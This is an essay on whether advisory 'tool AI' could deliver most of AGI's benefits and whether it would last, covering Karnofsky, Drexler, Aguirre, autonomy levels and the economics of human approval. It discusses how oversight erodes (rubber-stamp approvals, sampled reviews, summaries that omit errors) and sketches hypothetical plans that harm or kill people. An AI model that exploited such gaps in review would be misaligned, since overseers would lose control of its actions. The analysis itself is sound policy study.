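# Could advisory AI match the outcomes of AGI, and would it last? The debate over tool AI

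## What are tool AI and AGI, and what would it mean for tool AI to be stable?

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that gives people information, predictions or plans and leaves them to decide and act. An AI agent chooses actions towards a goal, carries them out and observes the results. A route planner on a phone is a tool and a self-driving car is an agent, although the two may run much the same calculation.

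Several of the largest AI companies have set out to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely meaning a system that can do most of the mental work people do. Those who hope for AGI expect it to bring cures, scientific discoveries and fast economic growth. Many of them also fear it, and much of that fear is about systems that act without anyone's approval. Tool AI is a proposal to get the benefits with less of the danger by building advisory systems. The debate over it centers on two questions. How much of the value of general autonomous systems could advisory systems deliver? And if the world stopped at advisory systems, would it stay there? These questions are separate, because someone could think advisory systems would deliver nearly all the value and still expect developers to abandon them within a year.

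The term "tool AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces it to a July 2011 piece in which Karnofsky discussed an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky gave a fuller version of the idea in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small research group that worked on how to make a superhuman agent safe. He complained that the group assumed, with little argument, that any AGI would have to be an agent.

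### One calculation, two endings

Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes the difference between a tool and an agent as two short procedures. Both begin with the instruction "Calculate which action A would maximize parameter P, based on existing data set D." The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person by reporting what A is, what would probably happen along the way if someone did it, and which other actions scored well.

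Karnofsky's example is Google Maps. The data are the road map and the traffic, the actions are the possible routes, and the score reflects things like distance and likely delays. The program displays the best route, and the driver can take it, change the settings, email it to a friend or ignore it. If the program drove the route instead of displaying it, it would be roughly a self-driving car. The match is only rough because Karnofsky's agent runs once and stops, while real agents run in a loop. A car has to repeat the calculation many times a second because its own movements change the data.

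Karnofsky claimed that an AI can run as a tool as long as programmers can separate the calculation from the execution. He thought they could do this for nearly all software, and gave the example of Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson spoke its answers on television, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidates on a screen with a score beside each. He allowed that some routes to AGI might not permit the separation, such as copying a human mind onto a computer.

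With today's language models, the separation is easy to see, at least mechanically. The model produces text, and ordinary software around it, known as a scaffold, either shows the text to a person or passes it to another program that runs it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a line or two of code for each kind of system. The code for the simplest system prints the model's output. The code for a system near the top of the paper's scale of autonomy is a loop that keeps executing the next step until the model's output ends it.

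An adviser might need to collect more data, which is an action. Karnofsky answered that a tool takes its data as fixed and, if more would help, reports what to collect and why. Programmers could allow it a short list of harmless actions, such as queries to an online service. Over time, they could drop human review of particular data-collection steps that had proved to work as intended. But if operators remove review steps one by one, they end up with something other than an adviser, and the two procedures don't mark the point where that happens.

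What makes something a tool is also ambiguous. The forum LessWrong describes tool AI as lacking goal-seeking behaviour of its own, which is a claim about the system's internal workings. Karnofsky makes the same claim when he distinguishes his tool from an "oracle", a system that has a goal but that people confine to answering questions. From outside, a tool and an oracle look alike because both take questions and return answers. It is cleaner to define tool AI by who decides and who acts, which an outsider can check, and to treat the absence of goals as a separate claim that may turn out false.

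### How much may a tool do?

An online shop could use AI to handle refund requests in four ways. As an adviser, the system reads a complaint and recommends paying or refusing. As a drafter, it also fills in the form and writes the reply, and a clerk sends both. As an executor with approval, it prepares the payment but waits for the clerk to click "yes" before sending it. This wait is an approval step, a point at which the system stops until a person accepts, changes or rejects its work. As an executor with later review, it sends the payment without waiting, and the clerk looks through the week's payments on Friday.

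The adviser and the drafter are tool AI under any definition, and the executor with later review is an agent. The executor with approval is harder to classify, because the clerk decides but the system acts. A lot of the disagreement about tool AI is about this case, because a clerk who checks each action carefully has a very different role from one who clicks "yes" four hundred times a day.

Engineers met the same problem long before language models. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea machines, and the levels of driving automation later became a reference point for regulation. The Google DeepMind paper *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes six levels for AI in general.

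| Level | Division of work | An example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and hands over small chores | Looking something up with a search engine |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only on request | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI settle goals and tasks as equals | Training at chess against a chess program |
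| 4. Expert | The AI drives; the person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery, as in protein folding |
| 5. Agent | The AI works with full autonomy | A personal assistant that runs on its own |

They use "tool" only for level 1. Karnofsky's "tool AI" also includes level 2 and part of level 3.

A chat assistant that answers questions and drafts letters belongs at level 2. A coding agent is harder to place because its level depends on a setting. Anthropic's manual page *Choose a permission mode* describes this setting for Claude Code, its program for working on software projects. In planning mode, Claude Code explores the project, with edits blocked until the user approves a plan, which makes it close to a consultant. In manual mode, it reads files freely but stops for permission before most edits, commands and network requests, which makes it an executor with approval, at around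 level 3. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions in the user's place, and most of the work runs without a pause. This is probably level 4, though the paper's scale leaves room for argument.

 On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, auto is the mode in which terminal sessions now start.

A user can therefore move one model between levels 2, 3 and 4 with a keystroke. Morris and colleagues note that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible but doesn't determine which level people choose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They imagine asking one agent, with the same model and software throughout, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At their lowest level, the user plans the research while the agent suggests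 search terms and summarises reports on demand. At their highest, the agent plans the research, reads, downloads data, runs the analysis and delivers a finished report, while the user has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

Mitchell and colleagues instead grade systems by how much the model controls the program's course. Their top level is a system that writes and executes new code. A coding agent ranks near the top even when a person approves every command, so a scale based on the person's role is more useful for the question of tool AI.

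### What AGI adds

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). Many systems have only one or two of these properties. AlphaFold is extremely competent, but only at predicting the shapes of proteins. A chat assistant is broad and often very able, but acts only when a user prompts it. A robot vacuum cleaner runs unattended, but can only clean floors. Aguirre's full AGI would perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, without help or oversight, which no individual human can do.

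Each property is a matter of degree. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also grade generality, on a scale that tops out at a system that can perform the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

Aguirre's definition suits the debate because it separates autonomy, the disputed property, from generality and intelligence. The strongest form of tool AI is high in generality and intelligence but low in autonomy. Other definitions differ on whether AGI must be autonomous. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues define AGI by performance and generality alone. Karnofsky's phrase "tool-AGI" makes sense under their definition but is close to a contradiction under Aguirre's. Here AGI means a system that combines autonomy, generality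 and intelligence.

Aguirre's definition of "Tool AI" includes narrow, controllable agents and excludes only systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. His optimism about what tools could achieve is therefore partly about systems that act, and does not necessarily apply to systems that only advise.

### What would an adviser have to match?

Aguirre describes large incentives to build AGI and superintelligence. Those who pursue superintelligence talk about curing all diseases, reversing ageing, and making breakthroughs in energy and space travel. Companies see a chance to capture a significant part of the world's roughly $100 trillion of annual output by automating paid labour. Governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership, and he thinks they privately see AGI as a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons.

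Military and commercial advantage depend on being ahead of rivals, whereas a cure is worth having even if another laboratory found a different one last month. An air-defence system that gives excellent advice two seconds too late may be worth nothing, and a trading firm with the second-fastest system may lose the trade. Advisory AI could therefore do very well in science and medicine but badly in any contest where a small lead decides the outcome.

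To say how well, one needs a measure. Call it the captured share: the gain from advisory AI divided by the gain from autonomous AI, with both gains measured against people working without AI. If *H* is what people achieve alone, *T* what they achieve with an adviser and *G* what an autonomous system achieves, then

captured share = (*T* − *H*) / (*G* − *H*).

Suppose people alone solve 40 of 100 problems, people with an adviser solve 70, and an autonomous system solves 80. The adviser adds 30 and the autonomous system adds 40, so the captured share is 30/40, or 75%. Dividing 70 by 80 would give 87.5%, which overstates the adviser's contribution because it includes problems that people could already solve.

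The share can be above 100% or below 0%. If people with an adviser solved 85 problems, the share would be 45/40, or 112.5%, because the people would be adding something the autonomous system lacked. If bad advice reduced the number they solved to 35, the share would be -5/40, or -12.5%. The measure only works if the autonomous system does better than people alone, because otherwise there is no gain to take a share of.

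Counting solved problems can also mislead when some are worth far more than others. If the autonomous system solves everything the assisted people solve, plus ten more problems that are each worth ten ordinary ones, the adviser's gain is still 30, but the autonomous system's gain is 30 plus 100. The captured share then falls to about 23%. A fair comparison also has to account for time and cost, since 70 solutions in a year are not equivalent to 70 in a week. It should also use the same underlying model as both the adviser and the autonomous system, as in the example from Feng and colleagues. Otherwise, a gain from a better model could be mistaken for a gain from autonomy.

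### Two meanings of "stable"

People who argue about whether tool AI would last tend to confuse local optima, which concern how good an arrangement is, with stable equilibria, which concern whether anyone has a reason to change it. A local optimum is an arrangement that is better than any slight variation of it, though a very different one may be better still, just as a hilltop may be lower than a distant mountain. A stable equilibrium is a situation that no party can gain by leaving on its own, and that returns after a small disturbance.

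An arrangement can be a local optimum without being an equilibrium. Suppose everyone at an outdoor concert is sitting on the grass and can see. If one person stands up, she sees better but the ten people behind her see worse, so the audience as a whole is worse off. The same is true of any small departure from everyone sitting. But each person still has a reason to stand, and once a few do, the people behind them have to stand to see.

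A stable equilibrium can also fail to be a local optimum. Suppose a weekly meeting is set for nine, but everyone arrives at ten past. Nobody gains by coming earlier alone, because they would just wait, or by coming later, because they would miss the start. A newcomer who arrives at nine one week will come at ten past the next, so the habit is stable. But it isn't a local optimum, because if everyone came a minute earlier, everyone would leave a minute earlier.

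Tool AI could resemble the concert. Suppose the refund shop stops checking payments under twenty dollars, fraudsters notice, and the shop loses more to fraud than it saves in wages. A fully automatic system with fraud detection designed for it might beat both arrangements, but the shop will not reach it by relaxing one check at a time. Advisory AI is then a local optimum for the shop, because a small step towards autonomy leaves it worse off. For society, the comparison also includes accidents and loss of control. By that measure, advisory AI might be better than any nearby arrangement even while individual companies gain by leaving it.

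It could also resemble the meeting. Insurers, courts and professional bodies might all expect a human signature and penalize any firm that acted without one, even where a little more autonomy would benefit everyone.

Or it could be neither. If errors have become so rare that checking small refunds costs more than it saves, dropping the check is an improvement, and the first shop to drop it gains on its competitors. The same then happens with larger refunds. The shops give up tool AI through a series of sensible adjustments, without anyone deciding to.

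Gwern Branwen calls reliance on tool AI a "highly unstable equilibrium" because he thinks users of agents would outcompete users of tools. If he is right about the competition, it is not an equilibrium at all, since someone could gain by switching to agents while everyone else kept using tools.

Capturing a high share of the gain also doesn't settle whether advisory AI would last. It might capture 95% and still disappear from a market in which the remaining 5% determines who gets the customers. If the rules made it expensive to move away from advisory AI, it might last for decades while capturing only a third of the gain.

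## Why might advisory AI deliver most of what AGI promises?

How much of AGI's value advisory AI could deliver depends on how much of the work lies in finding an answer rather than acting on it. If a chemist wants a molecule that blocks a particular protein, finding it may take ten years and ordering it from a supplier a week, so an AI adviser that finds it has done nearly all the work. If she wants her house cleaned, even perfect advice leaves nearly all the work to her. People who expect a great deal from tool AI think most hopes for AGI resemble the chemist's search for a molecule.

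### Plans without execution

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that an AGI running as a tool "could be extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AGI running as an agent. Both do the same calculation, so someone who reads the tool's report has the agent's plan and only has to carry it out.

Karnofsky's boldest example was AI safety itself. The Singularity Institute hoped to write a "Friendly" utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes that would lead an immensely powerful agent to do what people want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory first, because he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback and this one would get no trial run. With a tool, researchers could test a candidate rule by asking which plan scores best under it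 and reading the answer before any machine acted. If the rule gave high scores when people reported being happy, for example, the best plan might be to threaten anyone who reported otherwise, and researchers could see that flaw before it harmed anyone.

He thought a tool could also help improve AI. Programmers could use it in a self-improvement process that stops after a fixed number of rounds and produces another tool.

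All of this relies on people understanding the tool's report. In the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one reader imagined a program that plans for "peace on earth" and displays only an invitation to press Enter. Two years later, everyone is dead. Karnofsky's tool is supposed to describe a plan's likely intermediate outcomes, which here would include those deaths. But a plan for a whole economy has far more intermediate outcomes than anyone could read, so the software has to select which to show, and its usefulness depends on how well it selects. Later designs, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", are meant to give explanations people could trust.

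Another reader objected that agents have real advantages in speed and capability, and listed self-driving cars, high-frequency trading, autopilots, guided missiles and pacemakers. The objection is right about advisory AI. A pacemaker that only gave advice would be useless, and the captured share would be about zero. But a pacemaker doesn't need AGI. Most of the listed systems are narrow, and Aguirre's broader definition of tool AI allows them. The examples show that a world without autonomous machines would give up a lot, but they don't show that it would need AGI.

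Karnofsky's argument works best when a plan is hard to find, easy to communicate, and still good by the time people act on it. A proof, a bridge design or a molecule meets all three conditions.

### Many services instead of one agent

A single planner that can answer any question is still a very powerful and general system. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that anyone needed to build one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how AI is made, with research and development producing systems that each perform some range of tasks, or in his terms provide a service. His example is translation, which could become superhuman without becoming dangerous. A translation system might even benefit from knowing a great deal about the world. Knowledge of shipping law, for instance, helps it translate a shipping contract without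 giving it any task besides translating.

Drexler argues that a collection of AI services can fill its own gaps, because developing new services is itself a service. If a hospital needs something that no existing system can do, a development service builds a system that can. The collection as a whole is then general, although no single system in it has to be. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services" and expects its coverage to approach the full range of human tasks over time. The services can include agents, but he sees them as one kind of service rather than as what drives progress.

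Suppose engineers want a new pump for a hospital's water supply. One service turns their description into a specification, and another proposes designs. Others simulate each design, look for ways it could fail and estimate its cost. The engineers then compare the designs' prices and risks and choose one. Each service stops when it has delivered its output, and none has the job of getting a pump built. Drexler argues that high-level design work generally divides into parts like these. He also regards human oversight of design as a source of value rather than an obstacle. That is plausible here, because the engineers will know things about the hospital that nobody wrote into the specification.

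Drexler considers AI research the most important case, because services that improve AI would speed up the development of every other service. The work includes choosing tasks, designing systems, training and testing them, deploying them, collecting feedback and making upgrades. He argues that people can stay in charge without slowing this work down if they guide and monitor it from outside the central research loop rather than participating in it. He treats applications that act on the outside world separately, as they raise their own concerns.

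But once the research loop runs without waiting for anyone, it no longer counts as advisory AI. Its human monitors review decisions after they are made, like the clerk who looks through the week's refunds on Friday. Drexler looks forward to the "potentially thorough automation of human tasks". If he is right, the world could have nearly everything it wants from AI without building a single, unified, general agent, but not necessarily with people making all the decisions.

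The services also have to be connected. Engineers can carry results between five of them by hand, but with five hundred, somebody will write software to do this and to decide which service to call next when a simulation fails. The combined system then chooses steps towards a goal and observes the results, which makes it an agent even though none of its parts is one. It therefore has most of the properties that tool AI was supposed to avoid. Having people connect the services by hand is safer but slower. Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

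### Experts with strong tools

Aguirre makes the broadest claim in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, where he writes that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He points out that existing AI systems are powerful and that people have only begun to find uses for them. Many of the most capable systems, such as those for scientific prediction, speech and games, are narrow. General systems that only answer questions are also very useful. Developers can combine these systems with ordinary software into a larger system that people can follow and monitor, and in which no single part comes close to AGI.

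Human experts supply what advisory AI lacks. Aguirre says better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because the world already has human ones. Biologists and chemists with powerful tools could speed up medical progress. He contrasts a server farm holding a million digital geniuses with the millions of people whose genius AI could help bring out.

Tools that doubled the output of five million researchers would add as much work as a million digital geniuses who each did the work of five. But the digital workforce could grow faster. A company could build a second server farm in a year or two, while a country needs a couple of decades to raise and train more scientists. This would give the autonomous system a growing lead if scientific progress depends mainly on the amount of thinking. Its advantage would be smaller if progress depends on experiments that can't be sped up,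 because the extra geniuses would spend much of their time waiting for results.

Aguirre concedes that curing all diseases would take longer with tools, and he calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting, since even the best medicine would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society.

He thinks people could probably manage these tools, provided the tools stay comparable in power to the most advanced systems of March 2025, the date of the essay. This condition concerns whether people can manage the tools, but it also limits his claim about their usefulness, because his proposal doesn't include tools that nobody can manage.

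The most advanced AI systems are no longer the ones Aguirre was vouching for. According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), updates to Claude Code in late 2025 allowed it to complete complex programming tasks far more reliably and with far less supervision. Some technology commentators on X concluded that AGI had arrived, by which they meant programs that match or exceed people at most economically valuable tasks. Their definition is looser than Aguirre's, and they may have been carried away.

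It makes more sense to replace the date in the condition with a requirement about control. Freezing the condition at the level of March 2025 would mean withdrawing products that people now use every day, and letting "today" move with the calendar would rule nothing out. In a more recent Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), Aguirre similarly argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control. In the 2025 chapter, meaningful control requires that people be centrally involved and not hand over key decisions, and that any system that does act autonomously come with a guarantee. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other safety-critical machines. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but a comparable proof about a large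 AI model is still a goal.

More capable AI does not have to replace people at work. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes "Augmented Growth", in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, people stay "in the loop" for most work, and the economy booms. In another scenario, "Transformation Economy", equally capable AI causes significant economic disruption. The scenarios are planning exercises, not forecasts, so they show only that British officials consider both outcomes worth preparing for.

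As models improve, it gets harder for advice to capture almost all of an agent's gain, even though the advice improves too. The claim that tools could do almost everything AGI could was therefore easier to believe when agents could do very little. Suppose people alone solve 40 of 100 problems. With an early model, an unreliable agent solves 45, and people who take the model's advice solve 55. Advice adds 15 solved problems and the agent adds 5, so advice captures 300% of the agent's gain. With a better model, the agent solves 80 and advised people solve 75. The gain from advice has more than doubled, to 35, but the agent's gain is now 40, so the captured share has fallen to 87.5%.

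### A worked case: developing a drug

Aguirre's argument leans heavily on medicine, and developing a new drug involves both thinking and doing. The stages differ in what holds them up.

| Stage | What happens | What mostly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Researchers decide which protein or process in the body to change | Knowledge |
| Designing a molecule | Chemists look for a compound that does this without doing much else | Knowledge |
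| Laboratory work | Staff make the compounds and test them in cells and animals | Execution |
| Early trials | Doctors give the drug to small groups to check safety and find a dose | Trials: recruitment and waiting |
| Large trials | Doctors compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment | Trials: recruitment and waiting |
| Review | Officials examine the evidence and decide | Regulation |
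| Manufacture | Factories produce the drug to a consistent standard | Execution and regulation |

Suppose a hypothetical drug needs 12 years to reach approval: 2 to find a target and design the drug, 3 in the laboratory, 6 in trials and 1 in review. An advisory AI cuts the first stage to six months. It also saves a year in the laboratory by suggesting better experiments, and a year of trials by suggesting better doses and better-matched patients, for a total saving of 3.5 years. An autonomous system does all this and also runs a robotic laboratory day and night, which saves one more year. The advisory AI therefore delivers 3.5/4.5, or about 78%, of the time saved by the autonomous system.

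The result depends on where AI can save time. For a disease that scientists already understand well, finding the target and designing the drug might have taken only six months, leaving AI nothing to save at that stage. The adviser then saves 2 years and the autonomous system 3, so the adviser's share of the autonomous system's savings falls to 67%. For a poorly understood disease, the search for a target might take many years. If either system could cut five years from the target and design work, the savings would be 7 and 8 years, and the share would rise to 87.5%. Autonomy might also help with trials. If the autonomous system in the original example saved another year by recruiting patients and tracking down missing records, the share would fall to 3.5/5.5, or 64%.

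Slow clinical trials are a reason to expect less from AGI in medicine, but they don't bring an adviser any closer to matching it. The years that no AI can save don't affect the share of AGI's time savings that the adviser captures. If trials took 10 years instead of 6, and each system still saved the same amount of time, that share would still be 78%.

Trials strengthen the case for advisory AI when they limit how many drugs researchers can test. Suppose hospitals have room for 100 candidates a year and people alone already fill every place. A robotic laboratory that produces more candidates would only lengthen the queue. To get more successful drugs, researchers have to predict better which candidates will work. If people alone would pick 10 drugs that work, and either the adviser or the autonomous system would raise that to 20, the adviser captures 100% of the autonomous system's gain.

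The biggest gain might come from predicting a drug's effects so accurately that regulators would accept much smaller trials. An advisory AI could make those predictions as well as an AI agent could, but neither could make regulators accept them.

So Aguirre's claim is fairly strong for the parts of medicine where ignorance is the main obstacle, and weaker where the work means running thousands of experiments. Even there, laboratories could get some of the benefit from ordinary robots following a schedule that a scientist has approved.

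### A tool AI world in 2035

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, launched *AI Pathways*, an attempt to describe what a world built on these ideas would look like. It consists of two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, one about tool AI and the other about decentralised technology with an emphasis on defence. Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and revised their drafts over several rounds of feedback. The thirteen people who took part in the tool AI scenario included the economist Anton Korinek, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Saffron Huang of Anthropic and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording.

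Aguirre was also one of the thirteen, so the scenario is not independent support for his argument. The Foresight Institute published the scenarios, which run to 2035, as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. Petrini and Erkers assume that developers choose to scale up tools instead of agents, and ask what would follow. In their scenario, AI systems are advanced but controllable, and often narrow, and they speed up progress without replacing human judgement. The scenario can therefore illustrate how a tool AI world might work, but it can't show that developers would choose it.

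The scenario's economy also doesn't seem purely advisory. One reader quoted a passage from it describing national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. These robots and factories act without a person approving each movement. As with Aguirre and Drexler, some of the benefits of "tool AI" come from machines that take actions rather than give advice.

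Nearly every expert whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a tool AI future, at least for the near term. One reader found this surprising. He replied to the Foresight Institute's announcement, saying that banning AI agents had received little support in a survey he had run on LessWrong, and only one vote out of 39 in another on the Effective Altruism Forum. These were small polls of people who chose to answer, so they are weak evidence of opinion in general. They also asked about a ban, and someone can prefer a world of tools without wanting a law against agents. The reader himself noted that his question implied a permanent ban.

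One of the scenario's authors agreed that this might explain the difference. The people they interviewed had seen tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", she wrote, and might have reacted very differently to the idea of locking it in forever. She thought they wanted to keep the option of developing AGI later, after society had learned to live with tool AI and prepared better.

### Is it worth waiting?

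Aguirre argues that delaying AGI has option value, meaning that it keeps a choice open. Someone who is unsure about selling a house can still sell it next year, but may not be able to get it back after selling. Similarly, if AGI offers some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people who wait can still build it once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will live to enjoy it. If they rush and it goes badly, they may not get a second attempt.

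The argument doesn't require advisory AI to match AGI. It requires the wait to cost less than the safety it buys. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe from building AGI now, *q* the chance after waiting, and *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens. Let *D* be the benefits that people forgo while they wait, and *r* the chance that the pause fails and somebody builds AGI early anyway. If a failed pause is exactly as dangerous as building now, waiting is worthwhile when

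(1 − *r*)(*p* − *q*)*L* > *D*.

Suppose that waiting would reduce the risk from 10% to 4%. If the pause were certain to hold, it would be worth giving up to 6% of *L* for it. If the pause had an even chance of failing, that figure would halve to 3%. A failed pause could also be worse than no pause, for example if careful developers stopped and reckless ones continued. If failure raised the risk to 16%, an even chance of failure would cancel the expected benefit, and waiting would not be worth giving up any of *L*.

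Delaying AGI by a year means losing the part of its annual benefit that advisory AI doesn't deliver. If AGI's benefits would be the same every year, a ten-year delay loses one year's worth of them if advisory AI delivers 90%, and five years' worth if it delivers 50%. Advisory AI that falls well short of AGI can therefore still justify a short pause, but the losses from a permanent ban would grow every year.

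Critics reply that even a small annual shortfall can mean many deaths. If AGI would save three million lives a year and advisory AI would save two million, a million more people die for each year of delay. They do not benefit when the cure arrives later, and Aguirre's "almost everyone" leaves them out. Delay also means that some economic output is permanently lost, and that the world stays exposed for longer to pandemics and other dangers that AGI might have reduced.

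How to weigh those deaths against a catastrophe depends largely on what counts towards *L*. Someone who includes all the future generations that a catastrophe would prevent will accept a long delay to avoid a small risk. There is much more reason to hurry if only people alive today count, because many of them will die of diseases that AGI might cure.

Waiting doesn't automatically help either. If nobody learned anything about safety during a ten-year delay, *q* would equal *p*. Karnofsky's suggestion matters most here, because advisory AI could help researchers use the delay to test designs and find flaws before anyone ran those designs as agents.

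Unfortunately, advisory AI could also help people end the pause. As a reader told Karnofsky, tools can be used to build agents, and Drexler likewise says his services could make dangerous AGI agents easier to develop. Aguirre proposes laws to stop this. As the tools improve, the world loses less by waiting for AGI, but AGI also becomes easier to build.

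## How much is lost when a person must approve the work?

AI can give advice faster every year, but the person who reads it can't speed up nearly as much. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that this will push people to switch from tool AIs to agents. Once the AI's part of a job takes minutes, the person's part takes up most of the remaining time, and a firm that wants to go faster has to remove the person. His examples include trading, chess and drone warfare. He also thinks that acting makes AI more intelligent, but his economic argument would hold even if advisers and agents were equally intelligent.

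The argument relies partly on what people want from AI. Someone who asks for a route wants to arrive, and would happily skip both the directions and the driving. If that is typical, people would rather save the time they spend reading advice and acting on it.

### The slowest step

Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much they gain by speeding up part of a process. If *h* is the share of the original time that still needs a person, and AI does the rest *k* times faster, then

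speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

Suppose a person is still needed for 20% of a job and AI does the rest ten times faster. The job then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the person's 20% of the time, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times.

An agent could instead do the whole job *k* times faster without a person. If quality is the same and only output per hour matters, the captured share is 67% when *k* is 2, 29% when *k* is 10, and less than 4% when *k* is 100. The assisted person keeps getting faster as *k* rises, but approaches a ceiling that the agent doesn't have.

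The temptation to remove the person therefore grows as AI improves. Removing the person makes the work 2.8 times faster at *k* = 10 and about 21 times faster at *k* = 100. Gwern expects firms to sometimes accept an agent that is worse in many respects because it is much faster or cheaper. He also expects people to get worse at checking because they lose skills they no longer practise. Eventually they may introduce more errors than they correct.

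### What can one approval cover?

Amdahl's law treats *h* as given, but *h* depends on how people organise the approval. Suppose an AI takes 120 actions to do a job that would take a person 40 hours. The person could supervise the AI in several ways.

| What the person does | Person's time | *h* | Maximum speed-up | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every action for 4 minutes | 8 hours | 0.2 | 5 | Each action looks fine but the whole is bad |
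| Checks every action for 1 minute, using an AI summary | 2 hours | 0.05 | 20 | The summary omits the problem |
| Approves the plan | 1 hour | 0.025 | 40 | Circumstances change after approval |
| Approves the finished result | 2 hours | 0.05 | 20 | The harm happens along the way |
| Checks one action in ten for 4 minutes | 48 minutes | 0.02 | 50 | The bad action isn't in the sample |
| Clicks "yes" for 3 seconds per action | 6 minutes | 0.0025 | 400 | Almost anything |

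Approving the result works well when the work has no effect until somebody accepts it. An architect can check a finished drawing before anyone pours concrete, without having approved each line. It works badly for sending emails or moving money, because the emails or money have already gone by the time anyone reviews the result. If a person approves a plan instead, and the AI discovers halfway through that the plan won't work, the AI has to either stop and ask again, which raises *h*, or depart from what the person approved.

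A reviewer can catch common mistakes by checking only a sample of the AI's actions. If 5% of actions are wrong, a reviewer who checks one in ten will soon notice. But if one action in a thousand is disastrous, the same reviewer will miss nine out of ten disasters, and no one approves the actions outside the sample. Firms can send the riskiest actions to a person instead of choosing at random, but software then has to judge which actions are risky.

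AI can also help the person check the work, by explaining a change or pointing to the part most likely to be wrong. This is the most promising way to lower *h* without giving up approval, because the help can improve along with the AI that does the work. The danger is that the person approves the AI's description without checking the work itself. If the same model produced both, the description may omit a mistake that the model failed to notice while doing the work.

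Amdahl's law also describes a single job, whereas an office has many. In the original example, with every action checked and *k* = 10, the job takes 11.2 hours, and for 3.2 of them the person has nothing to check. If she spends that time approving actions in other jobs, she can complete five jobs in a 40-hour week, which is the maximum speed-up of 5, without a faster AI. Beyond that point, adding agents only lengthens the queue of requests. The office can complete more jobs only by hiring reviewers or spending less time checking each job.

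Reviewers who are busy all the time also cause long delays. In the simplest model of a queue, with requests arriving at random, a request takes on average twice as long as the review itself if the reviewer is busy half the time, and ten times as long if she is busy 90% of the time. So an office that wants quick approvals has to pay reviewers to be idle some of the time, which managers tend to dislike.

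### When approval becomes a formality

The last row of the table has the highest maximum speed-up, and a firm may have good financial reasons to end up there. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors, and each error costs $100. If 5% of actions contain an error, reviewing an action saves $4 on average, so a review that costs $3 is worthwhile. If better AI cuts the error rate to 1%, the same review saves only 80 cents, which is less than it costs. If a law or contract still requires the review, the firm will want to spend as little on it as possible.

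Rare disasters are a reason to keep checking. If one action in a million would cost $10 million, and the reviewer would catch it 80% of the time, each check saves an average of $8. But the 80% is doubtful, because someone who has approved hundreds of thousands of actions without seeing a serious error is unlikely to be reading closely when one arrives. Approval is most valuable here if people reserve it for a few consequential decisions, so that they still pay attention to each one.

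### An economy of workers and solvers

Amdahl's law doesn't account for how people would reorganise their work around AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) compares an economy in which AI can work alone with one in which it can only assist. It builds on an existing model of how firms use expertise. In the model, each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, the fraction of problems they can solve. A person can spend their time on one piece of work, such as drafting a contract, which produces one unit of output if they can solve the problem it involves and nothing otherwise.

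In a firm with two layers, less knowledgeable people become "workers", who attempt the routine work, and more knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help when workers get stuck. Every question takes up a fraction *c* of the solver's time, whether or not she knows the answer. Workers with knowledge *z* get stuck on a fraction 1 − *z* of their problems, so a solver can support *n* of them, where

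*c* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1.

If a question takes a tenth of the solver's time and workers can solve half their problems on their own, one solver can support 20 workers. If the solver can handle 90% of problems, the team of 21 produces 18 units, compared with 10.9 if the same people worked separately.

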